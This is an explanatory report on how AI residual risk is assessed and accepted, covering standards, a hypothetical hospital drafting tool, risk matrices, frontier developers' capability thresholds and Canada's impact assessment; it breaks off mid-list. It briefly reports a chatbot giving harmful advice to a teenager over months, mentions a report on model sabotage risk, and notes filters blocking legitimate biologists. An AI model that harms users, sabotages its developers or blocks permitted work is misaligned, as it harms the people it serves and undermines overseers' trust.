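# Numerical and written assessment of AI risk, and the acceptance of residual risk at release

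## What residual risk is and how an AI risk assessment works

Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Every organisation that uses an AI system carries some, whether the system is a chatbot with millions of users or a tool that drafts letters in one hospital. Before release, someone has to judge how large this risk is and decide whether to accept it. Some organisations express that judgement as a number, others as a written argument, and many combine the two. Most of the methods predate AI and come from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and information security. They fit some AI systems much better than others.

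### Risk before and after safeguards

Much of the vocabulary comes from two documents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, to advise people who write safety standards. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, covers any kind of risk in any organisation. ISO confirmed that edition in 2023 and is drafting its replacement.

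ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. Guide 51 defines it as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The second definition suits release decisions better, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives it priority because the paper also focuses on safety. But ISO/IEC define harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, so discrimination and breaches of privacy, both common worries with AI, are not covered unless the assessor widens the definition.

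Inherent risk is the risk before anyone applies safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as human review, filtering or restricted access. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It depends on how well the safeguards work, which may be less well than their designers assumed.

A hypothetical hospital group makes these terms concrete. It wants a language model, a program that generates text, to draft its discharge summaries. These documents go to a patient's own doctor after a hospital stay and list, among other things, the medicines to continue. Clinicians would review the drafts. The facts are:

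- The model would draft 50,000 discharge summaries a year.
- In 2,000 test drafts, 12 contained a medication error (0.6%).
- In a trial, reviewing clinicians caught 90% of such errors.
- About 5% of uncaught errors cause serious harm.
- Summaries that staff write without the model carry an uncaught error in 0.1% of cases.

The test drafts are evidence about inherent risk, the risk before safeguards are applied, because the safeguard is clinical review and no clinician had yet corrected them. The last figure describes the hospital as it is now, so it is relevant to marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. Absolute risk is the total risk, regardless of what others do.

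The risk "before safeguards", however, depends on whose safeguards are meant. The company that built the model has presumably applied its own, and the 0.6% already reflects them. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, separates the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user's. The developer's residual risk is therefore the hospital's starting point, and a claim that residual risk is low means little unless it is clear whose safeguards it counts.

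### The sequence of an assessment

An assessment starts with the acceptance criterion, a rule set in advance for how much risk is acceptable. ISO puts this step first, along with decisions about how to measure likelihood and consequences and how to handle several risks at once. ISO also calls the criteria "dynamic" and open to amendment, so an organization can correct them in good faith but can also change them to get the result it wants.

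The next step is identification, which ISO/IEC begin with the people likely to use the product, including vulnerable users, and anyone else it affects. The team then considers the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. In the hospital's case, a tired doctor might sign a draft without reading it. The team then lists hazards at every stage of the product's life. Ziosi and colleagues describe several structured ways of doing so. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. For the hospital's tool, these would point to a summary that leaves out the dose, or gives a higher or lower one than the doctor prescribed. A fishbone analysis starts with a bad outcome and works back to its possible causes. The team enters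 its findings in a risk register, which should also record the assumptions behind them.

Analysis then establishes how likely and how severe each harm is. Guide 51 breaks likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the hospital, exposure depends on how many summaries the model drafts, the event is a medication error that gets past review, and a pharmacist who queries an odd prescription may still limit the damage. The test drafts and the review trial are evidence for this step. ISO adds that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe. It recommends combining techniques in such cases.

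Evaluation compares the result with the criterion. The organisation may then do nothing further, keep its existing controls, consider more safeguards, study the risk longer or reconsider its objectives. People easily forget the last option. The hospital, for example, could conclude that it wants help with the narrative part of a summary but does not need a model for the medication list.

If the risk is too high, the next step is to reduce it, and ISO/IEC rank the ways of doing so. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. They choose this order because a safeguard built into the product tends to keep working, while guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may not follow instructions. The hospital might copy the medication list straight from the pharmacy record (design), have a clinician check the draft (guard), or print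 a warning at the top of the draft (information). It relies on the clinician's check, which ranks second. The ranking is harder to apply to AI. Ziosi and colleagues liken filtering harmful material out of training data to inherently safe design, but the evidence they review suggests that filtering works better for removing specialised scientific knowledge than for simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

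The team evaluates the risk again after each new safeguard, because a safeguard can work less well than expected or create a new risk. For example, clinicians may learn to ignore warnings if every draft carries one. The team repeats this process until the remaining risk meets the criterion or the organisation gives up. The organisation then decides whether to release the system fully, restrict or delay its release, or not release it at all. Assessment continues after that decision. ISO notes that people often present the process as sequential, but in practice it is iterative. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public-sector teams that build, buy or run AI products, adds that AI systems keep changing, so there is no "final version" to validate.

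### Points scores, probability estimates and documented assessments

Sources disagree about what makes a risk assessment quantitative, so a manager learns very little from hearing that one was. The UK government tells teams to "quantify" each risk by scoring its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores. Evrin (2021), in *Risk Assessment and Analysis Methods*, calls the same multiplication qualitative. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, calls scales of this kind "semi-quantitative".

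NIST calls a risk assessment quantitative if its numbers keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment, and semi-quantitative if they do not.

A points score fails that test because it is a position on a ranking scale whose steps have no fixed size, not a probability. The UK toolkit, for example, gives a probability range for each likelihood level. Level 2 covers 5% to 20% and level 4 covers 50% to 80%, so a risk at level 4 is not twice as likely as one at level 2. Level 1 covers everything below 5%, so a chance of one in 25 gets the same score as a chance of one in a million. The table also gives no time period for its percentages, so a team has to decide whether it is scoring a single draft or a year of drafts.

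A probability estimate is a number, with a range, for how often a harm will happen or how much harm to expect over a stated period. Evrin's example is the annual loss expectancy, the cost of one incident multiplied by the number of incidents expected in a year. If a failure that destroys $1 million of equipment happens once every ten years on average, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Someone who has never seen the assessment can compare that figure with the price of a backup system, but couldn't do the same with a score of 12.

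The estimate may still be wrong. Evrin names missing data as the most common problem with quantitative work and notes that figures are not accurate merely because they are numerical. NIST similarly warns about subjective judgements "buried" inside a calculation. If an expert's guess is entered in a spreadsheet, the result can look like a finding. Events can contradict a probability estimate, but it is hard to say what would contradict a score of 12.

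A documented assessment is a written argument, with evidence, that reaches a judgement on risk in words. NIST calls a rating of "low" or "high" qualitative, but a one-word rating is closer to a points score than to a documented assessment, because it gives no reasons. For the hospital, a documented assessment would explain why the 2,000 test drafts resemble the real workload, why reviewers should perform on the wards as they did in the trial, and what would change the conclusion. It may well include probability estimates. The most formal version is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reader can see and challenge every step of a documented assessment, but two long arguments are much harder to rank than two numbers.

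### Accepting a risk is a decision

The hospital cannot tell from any of these forms whether it should go ahead. NIST's *Measurements for Information Security* (2020), a terminology page, defines measurement as obtaining quantitative values through quantitative assessment. Accepting a risk produces no such value. The likelihood and severity stay the same, and only what the organisation does about them changes.

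Sources classify acceptance differently, which slightly obscures the fact that accepting a risk leaves it unchanged. The UK government lists acceptance among four ways to treat a risk, alongside avoiding it, limiting it and transferring it to a third party. ISO likewise includes "retaining the risk by informed decision" among its treatment options. Ziosi and colleagues do not count acceptance as mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm. Their classification is better for safety purposes, since a patient is just as exposed after a register marks a risk as "treated: accepted" as before.

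Deciding whether to release a system requires judgement even when the criterion is a precise threshold, because people choose the threshold. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society", and ISO ties risk criteria to an organisation's own values, objectives and resources. Someone must also judge whether the evidence is good enough to compare with the threshold. Two hospitals with identical test results could reach opposite decisions without either making a factual error. The decision therefore needs a risk owner, a named person or body with authority to accept the residual risk and answer for it. In some settings the law adds further duties.

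### Known and unknown limitations

The 12 faulty drafts are evidence of a known limitation. The hospital can count such errors, add a safeguard against them and debate whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It cannot do this for a limitation it doesn't know about. Suppose the model confuses doses when a patient has moved between two wards on the same day, and the test set included no such patient. The 0.6% would not reflect the problem, and the reviewers would have no reason to look for it.

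The definition of residual risk covers both identified and unidentified risk. IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that reproduces ISO's 2009 risk vocabulary, notes that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". Any figure for residual risk therefore covers only the part that somebody has recognised. ISO/IEC similarly take "safe" to mean protected from recognised hazards only. They discourage using the word as an adjective and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

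Many limitations fall between the two, as gaps that a team knows about but has not filled. Clinicians in a trial may read more carefully than clinicians at the end of a night shift, so the hospital has reason to doubt its 90% figure without knowing the true one. To allow for such errors, an assessor can keep a safety margin between the assessment's result and the acceptance criterion. A margin helps less against a hazard nobody has thought of, because the assessor has no basis for choosing its size. Gradual release, monitoring and a way to withdraw the system help more with such hazards. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide now under revision, states that being unable to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

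### Why general-purpose models are harder to assess

The hospital's risk is fairly easy to assess. It can count drafts, and the error is one a pharmacist can recognise. It also has a reviewer in the right place and a record of how staff perform without the model. A developer that offers the same model to the public has none of these advantages. Its users want tax advice, computer code, companionship and much else, so it can never finish the list of intended uses and foreseeable misuses that the rest of the sequence depends on. Standards bodies wrote most AI-specific risk standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived, and Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A model's capabilities also depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and what software they build around it.

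Risk analysis is difficult too. Developers mostly test capabilities, but a capability becomes a risk only when someone has a way and a reason to use it for harm. The tests can also understate what a model can do if testers give it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. Many safeguards are too new to have a track record. Incident databases could provide some of the missing evidence, but most depend on voluntary reports, which tend to cover the events that drew attention rather than the most frequent or most severe. Tests of model behaviour often cover short conversations, so they can miss harms that build up slowly across many. Ziosi and colleagues cite the suicide of a 16-year-old in April 2025, after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT had given harmful advice.

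A developer with a good analysis of each risk would still have to combine them. Losses from cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and discrimination against job applicants have no common unit, and there is no agreed rule on whether one unacceptable risk should prevent the release of an otherwise acceptable model.

The hospital avoids most of this only while its use of the tool stays narrow. The tool runs on a general-purpose model, and if doctors begin to ask it for dosing advice, the 2,000 test drafts do not show how it will perform. The same is true if the supplier replaces the underlying model, which the UK government gives as a reason to reassess. The hospital also cannot simply adopt the developer's assessment because, as NIST warns, the organisation that builds a system and the one that deploys it may measure risk differently.

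## Setting the level of acceptable risk before assessing

The hospital group could require that its drafting tool let through no more medication errors than staff do now, or that it seriously harm no more than one patient a year. Both rules are reasonable. On the test figures, the tool would pass the first and fail the second, so managers who choose a rule after seeing the figures are in effect choosing whether the tool passes.

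They can do this without being dishonest. By the time the results arrive, the group has paid for a trial and perhaps announced a launch date, and the rule that lets the project go ahead will tend to look like the sensible one. Choosing the rule early also lets the assessors know what to measure. They need to count errors in ordinary summaries if the rule compares the tool with staff, but follow patients after discharge if it limits how many are harmed.

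Setting the criterion early also gives developers of advanced models a reason to prepare safeguards. If a company has declared that an ability is unsafe without certain safeguards, its staff have a reason to build them before the ability arrives. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its author wanted the policies to act as "forcing functions" in this way.

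### Numerical criteria in other industries

Aviation has the best-known figure. Regulators in the United States and Europe require every catastrophic failure condition, roughly one that would destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board, to be "extremely improbable". Their guidance puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour for each failure condition. Regulators worked out the limit from the accident record. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so regulators allowed systems one such accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and divided this allowance equally among them.

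Flight testing can't confirm the result because one aircraft would need more than 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers can still use the criterion because they know the failure rates of parts and can combine them. They must also show that no single failure would be catastrophic.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses a person's annual risk of death. It set out these bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

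- Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, the risk is normally unacceptable.
- Below 1 in a million, for either group, the risk is broadly acceptable.
- Between those limits the risk is tolerable only if the organisation has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable.

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, has a legal meaning. In 1949, in a case about a miner's death, the English Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a safeguard only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a pharmacist's check of every medication list would cost the hospital £60,000 a year and prevent harm that it values at £40,000. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject the check. Under ALARP the hospital would probably have to pay for it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit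 is not grossly disproportionate. An organisation must therefore keep looking for ways to reduce its risk even after that risk falls below the upper limit.

The requirement to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is harder to apply to a new technology. Someone has to estimate how much risk each safeguard removes. The UK's Health and Safety Executive usually accepts established good practice as evidence that an organisation has done enough, but developers of the most capable AI models have little established practice to point to.

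In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started instead from the risks people already run. For someone living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. These come to about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year, respectively. The goals are not legal limits. Deaths among neighbours are hard to predict, so the Commission's staff also use substitute goals that are easier to assess. One is that a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

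These figures don't transfer directly to AI, because each depends on a unit of exposure. HSE considers a one-in-a-million annual risk of death broadly acceptable for an individual. For a chatbot with 500 million users, that level of risk would mean 500 deaths a year. HSE recognised that individual limits can miss large accidents, so it proposed a separate limit under which an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year.

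### What frontier developers use instead

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly use capability tiers. Each tier describes a level of ability that triggers set safeguards or decisions when a model reaches it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. A developer can test what a model is able to do, but has much less idea how many people would use that ability to cause a disaster.

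OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. This threshold resembles HSE's limit for large accidents, but HSE attached a frequency to its 50 deaths, while OpenAI's definition sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be.

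For chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI describes three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives little advantage over public information or search engines, or minor help to experts | Finds relevant papers; gives general information that an expert must interpret |
| 2 | Gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Gives accurate, detailed guidance comparable to talking with a specialist |
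| 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | Discovers new agents; carries out every stage from design to deployment |

A "novice" at tier 2 is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because small increases can add up. If assessors instead compared each new model with its latest rival, each might add only a little, and the whole industry could pass the tier without any one model appearing to cross it.

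Words such as "meaningful" still leave much to judgement. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model may have reached a tier, then adds evidence such as expert testing and makes a "holistic judgment". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has a more exact tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches by solving, half the time, offensive security challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a model has reached this tier, but the test measures harm less directly. A model could pass the eight-hour challenges and still fail against a defended hospital network, or the reverse.

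A tier also does not determine whether a release is acceptable. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it does not define those levels numerically. Its staff use the tiers to determine how demanding the safeguards need to be, and people then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough.

### The European rules on tiers and margins

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and helps companies meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set criteria for accepting risk. For each risk they identify, they must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They may also use other measures, such as the model's tendencies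 or estimates of risk. Signatories must justify why the tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

Because signatories must define a tier their models have not yet reached, they have to write the next criterion before they have a model that might fail it. Without that tier, a company whose model had reached the highest one would have no agreed point at which to act again. Signatories must also estimate when they will reach the next tier, which gives them some warning of how soon they will need better safeguards.

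OpenAI's framework seems to fall short of the code on harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. The code requires tiers for a specified list of risks that includes manipulation, but OpenAI defines none for it and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release deals with such risks better than tests beforehand. That may well be true, but monitoring is a safeguard, and OpenAI would still need a rule for how much manipulation is too much.

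Signatories must also include a safety margin, which has to take account of three uncertainties:

- The source of the risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. The record of similar assessments counts here too.
- Safeguards may work less well than expected, because someone gets round them, switches them off or subverts them.

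The Commission gives no size for the margin, and Anthropic's experience suggests why. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure of scale that counts both computing power and better algorithms, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous ability. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer required, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges on its policy page that it had found its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. A company can keep to a vague margin more easily than a numerical one, but an outsider can hardly tell whether it has done so.

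### Treating a tier as reached when nobody can rule it out

Developers have also built in a margin by applying safeguards before confirming that a model has a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It could not clearly rule this out either, so it applied the stronger safeguards required for models with that capability. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, as able to help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it lacked definitive evidence of this. METR counts Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as a third case.

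Setting the acceptable level of risk in advance shifts the burden of proof. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the company could release a model with its existing safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt was a reason for more protection. This rule also suits the tests, which are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. A model that cannot answer basic laboratory questions, even with good prompting, is unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon, but a model that answers them all may also be unable to, because laboratory work takes skills that written questions do not capture. OpenAI makes the same point about its own evaluations, and treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do.

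Extra caution has drawbacks, such as filters that block legitimate biologists. A company can accept these when the stronger safeguards already exist and it can still release the model. Giving doubt the same weight is harder when nobody has yet worked out the safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, although it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its more capable models so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

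### The objection that capability is not risk

Critics of capability tiers can reasonably say that developers are measuring the wrong thing. A model that could help make a weapon poses little danger if only ten vetted researchers can use it and far more if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, yet its tier is the same in both cases. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, what they need besides the model, and how well the rest of society can defend itself.

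In August 2026 Anthropic reported on the risks of the models it had in mid-July, including their effect on AI research. An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold, which it described as an early warning. The two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but they mean that crossing a threshold is weak evidence of how much risk there is.

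Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, accept much of the objection but argue that a risk threshold, which directly sets how much risk is too much, is more principled than a capability threshold. Their example is a limit on how far a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of such risks are still unreliable. If estimates improve, risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part.

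For example, suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $1 billion. The developer believes that 50 groups attempt such an attack each year and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, which makes the existing risk about 1 in 2,000. The limit then allows each group's chance to rise to 3 in 100,000. The capability threshold is therefore any ability that would triple a group's chance of success, and the developer can design tests for it.

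US nuclear regulators did something similar when they used damage to the reactor core as a stand-in for deaths among people living nearby. But engineers can calculate how a damaged core releases radiation and test parts of that calculation, whereas nobody has good data on the 50 groups or their chances. If there are 500 groups, the same tripling adds ten times the permitted risk, and testing the model would not reveal the mistake.

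The proposal is still better than a capability threshold that is not tied to a stated level of risk. Someone who doubts that there are only 50 groups can dispute that figure and work out what would change. The phrase "meaningful help to novices" does not allow this, because it does not show how much harm its authors were prepared to accept.

### When developers change the thresholds

A criterion set in advance is of little use if the organisation rewrites it whenever a model comes close. Anthropic is the easiest company to check for this because it publishes a log of its changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report: one for automating AI research and one for novel chemical and biological weapons. The table below includes them along with other relevant changes to the policy since 2024:

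| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate autonomously now triggers more testing and preparation, not automatic safeguards | At the level first considered, the ability did not warrant stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | The company's own plans become separate from its recommendations for the whole industry | If one developer pauses while careless ones continue, the world may be less safe |
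| April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out that the wording was unclear |
| May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons is reworded | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| July 2026 | A large speed-up from AI does not count if overall progress is steady or slowing | A steady trend may simply continue rather than accelerate |

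Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. Double the normal rate means two years' worth of normal progress in one year. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

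Someone then pointed out that AI might be speeding up research enormously while other things slowed it down, leaving overall progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The change fits that purpose, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach. It took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date on which the August report assessed the company's models.

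In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a detailed commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new research wording harder to parse but acceptable. He worries more about the weapons threshold, which now depends on whether a model can stand in for the few hundred specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing a novel weapon. He considers this a reasonable main scenario but dislikes leaving out other routes to the same weapon. More broadly, he argues that companies should honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing "should not count", because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons not to count it. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changes made while a model is awaiting release.

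On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the research threshold, which counts against the harshest version of this complaint, that the company would keep rewording the threshold to avoid meeting it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company cited what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction, but a threshold that depends on a forecast is hard for outsiders to check.

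By then, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold also committed Anthropic to less. Before February 2026, its policy committed it to bring the absolute risk of its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Under the present policy, when a model meets the research threshold, the company must take measures such as closer monitoring and outside review of its risk reports. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead over its competitors. This changed the effect of the thresholds far more than any rewording did. GovAI defends the change on balance, preferring honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". That is a fair argument for revising a promise the company expects to break, but it does not help an outsider tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or doing what was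 convenient.

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission. Others can see what changed in a published log, but only after the decision is made. Anthropic could make the effect of a change much clearer by assessing the next model against both the old and the new wording and publishing both results. If the model passed only under the new wording, the company would have to defend the change with that result public.

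## Scoring risks with points and matrices

Capability tiers suit companies that train models and can test their capabilities. An organisation that only uses AI, and may have dozens of tools to assess, is more likely to score each risk on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, usually with five numbered levels each. A team picks a level on each side, multiplies the two numbers and checks which coloured band the result falls in. The boundaries between the bands serve as the acceptance criterion. In a typical scheme, a manager may accept a green risk, must try to reduce an amber one and cannot go ahead with a red one.

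### Scoring the hospital's drafting tool

Suppose the hospital group uses the matrix below, where scores from 1 to 4 are green, 5 to 12 amber and 15 to 25 red. It has 25 cells but only 14 different scores.

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 5** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| **Likelihood 4** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| **Likelihood 3** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
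| **Likelihood 2** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **Likelihood 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The group measures likelihood by the share of discharge summaries that go out with a medication error. Level 1 is less than 0.1%, and level 2 is 0.1% to 1%. On the severity scale, 4 is serious harm and 5 is death. If nobody reviewed the drafts, 0.6% would go out with an error, so the group scores the inherent risk as likelihood 2 × severity 4 = 8, which is amber. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors reduce the share to 0.06%, so the residual risk is 1 × 4 = 4, which is green.

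The score has only halved, from 8 to 4, although review has removed nine out of ten errors. It changes only when the error rate crosses 1 in 1,000, which happens once reviewers catch about 83% of errors. The score would stay at 8, the same as without review, if they caught 80%, and it would still be 4 if they caught 99%. The hospital already has reason to doubt that tired clinicians will match the 90% from the trial, and a score of 4 doesn't show how close the tool is to an amber rating.

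The number of patients does not affect the score either. If the group takes over more hospitals and the tool drafts 100,000 summaries a year instead of 50,000, it will harm about twice as many patients, but the residual score will still be 4. If the team defined likelihood by the number of errors a year, the score would rise only when an increase in scale moved likelihood up a level, and it would stop rising once likelihood reached level 5.

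Severity is hard to score because the same kind of error can have several outcomes. About 5% of uncaught medication errors cause serious harm, which scores 4. Suppose the other 95% score 2. UK government guidance allows a team to use either the highest severity, 4, or the weighted average, 2.1 (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 4). Using the average lowers the inherent score from 8 to about 4, so the tool is rated green even before human review of its drafts is taken into account.

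A team may also weight whole categories of risk by how much they matter to the organisation, which is a judgement that testing cannot settle. If the hospital multiplies patient-safety risks by 1.5 instead of 1, the residual score of 4 becomes 6 and the tool is rated amber again.

Some organisations score their safeguards separately. Ebersbach and Powers describe a "control effectiveness score" in *Quantifying the Qualitative Technology Risk Assessment* (2022), calculated as the number of safeguards that work divided by the total number. They warn that a score of 100% may mean little if the safeguards cover only part of the system, and that a score of 65% with full coverage may be more informative. The hospital could score 100% because clinical review and staff training both work as planned, even though no safeguard covers the doctors who have started asking the tool for dosing advice.

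### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government has a much more elaborate scheme, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, compared it with others, including questionnaires from Microsoft and the US government, and found that only Canada's scores answers. Departments must complete it when designing any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone gets a benefit or a permit. They complete it again before the system goes into use and publish the final result.

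The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026, lists 65 questions that add points to a "raw impact score". The example topics below are from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Whether the project is under intense public scrutiny |
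| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether its workings are hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The field the decision belongs to, such as health or licensing |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Whether the effects on people are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Whether the system uses personal information |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and ways for people to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 62 of these points (80%) deducts 15% from its raw score, and one that earns fewer deducts nothing. The resulting score, as a share of 169, determines the system's impact level.

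For instance, a raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. With 62 safeguard points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The deduction is the same whichever safeguards earned the points, so good privacy measures can lower the level of a system whose main danger is to people's health. During design, many questions are about what the team will do, so a department can earn points for plans. The second assessment is meant to check that the answers match the system the department built.

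The level determines which measures a department must take under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 and updated the questionnaire to match, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The table gives the main requirements on which the 2023 text and a draft of the amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), agree:

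| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review | Human involvement | Approval above the programme's senior official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert or body | The system may decide alone | None |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert or body | A human makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
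| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | At least two experts or bodies | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Departments must also analyse how a system at Level II or above affects different groups of people. The draft added some duties at Level I, the lowest level, including staff training and a notice to clients.

Like a capability tier, the level does not determine whether a system is acceptable. Even a Level IV system can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it. The score also does not measure residual risk. The Secretariat states that carrying out the required measures does not change a system's level, so a system keeps the same score after a department adds a human decision-maker and has two experts review it.

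### A completed assessment

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the department that handles federal pay, used an earlier version of the questionnaire for an AI assistant. The assistant gathers information and gives advice to staff who are working through a backlog of old pay cases, and the staff make the decisions. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows how many points each answer added:

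- intense public scrutiny: 3
- particularly vulnerable clients: 3
- assessments that require judgement or discretion: 4
- effects that are likely to be reversible: 2
- little to no impact on people's rights or freedoms: 1

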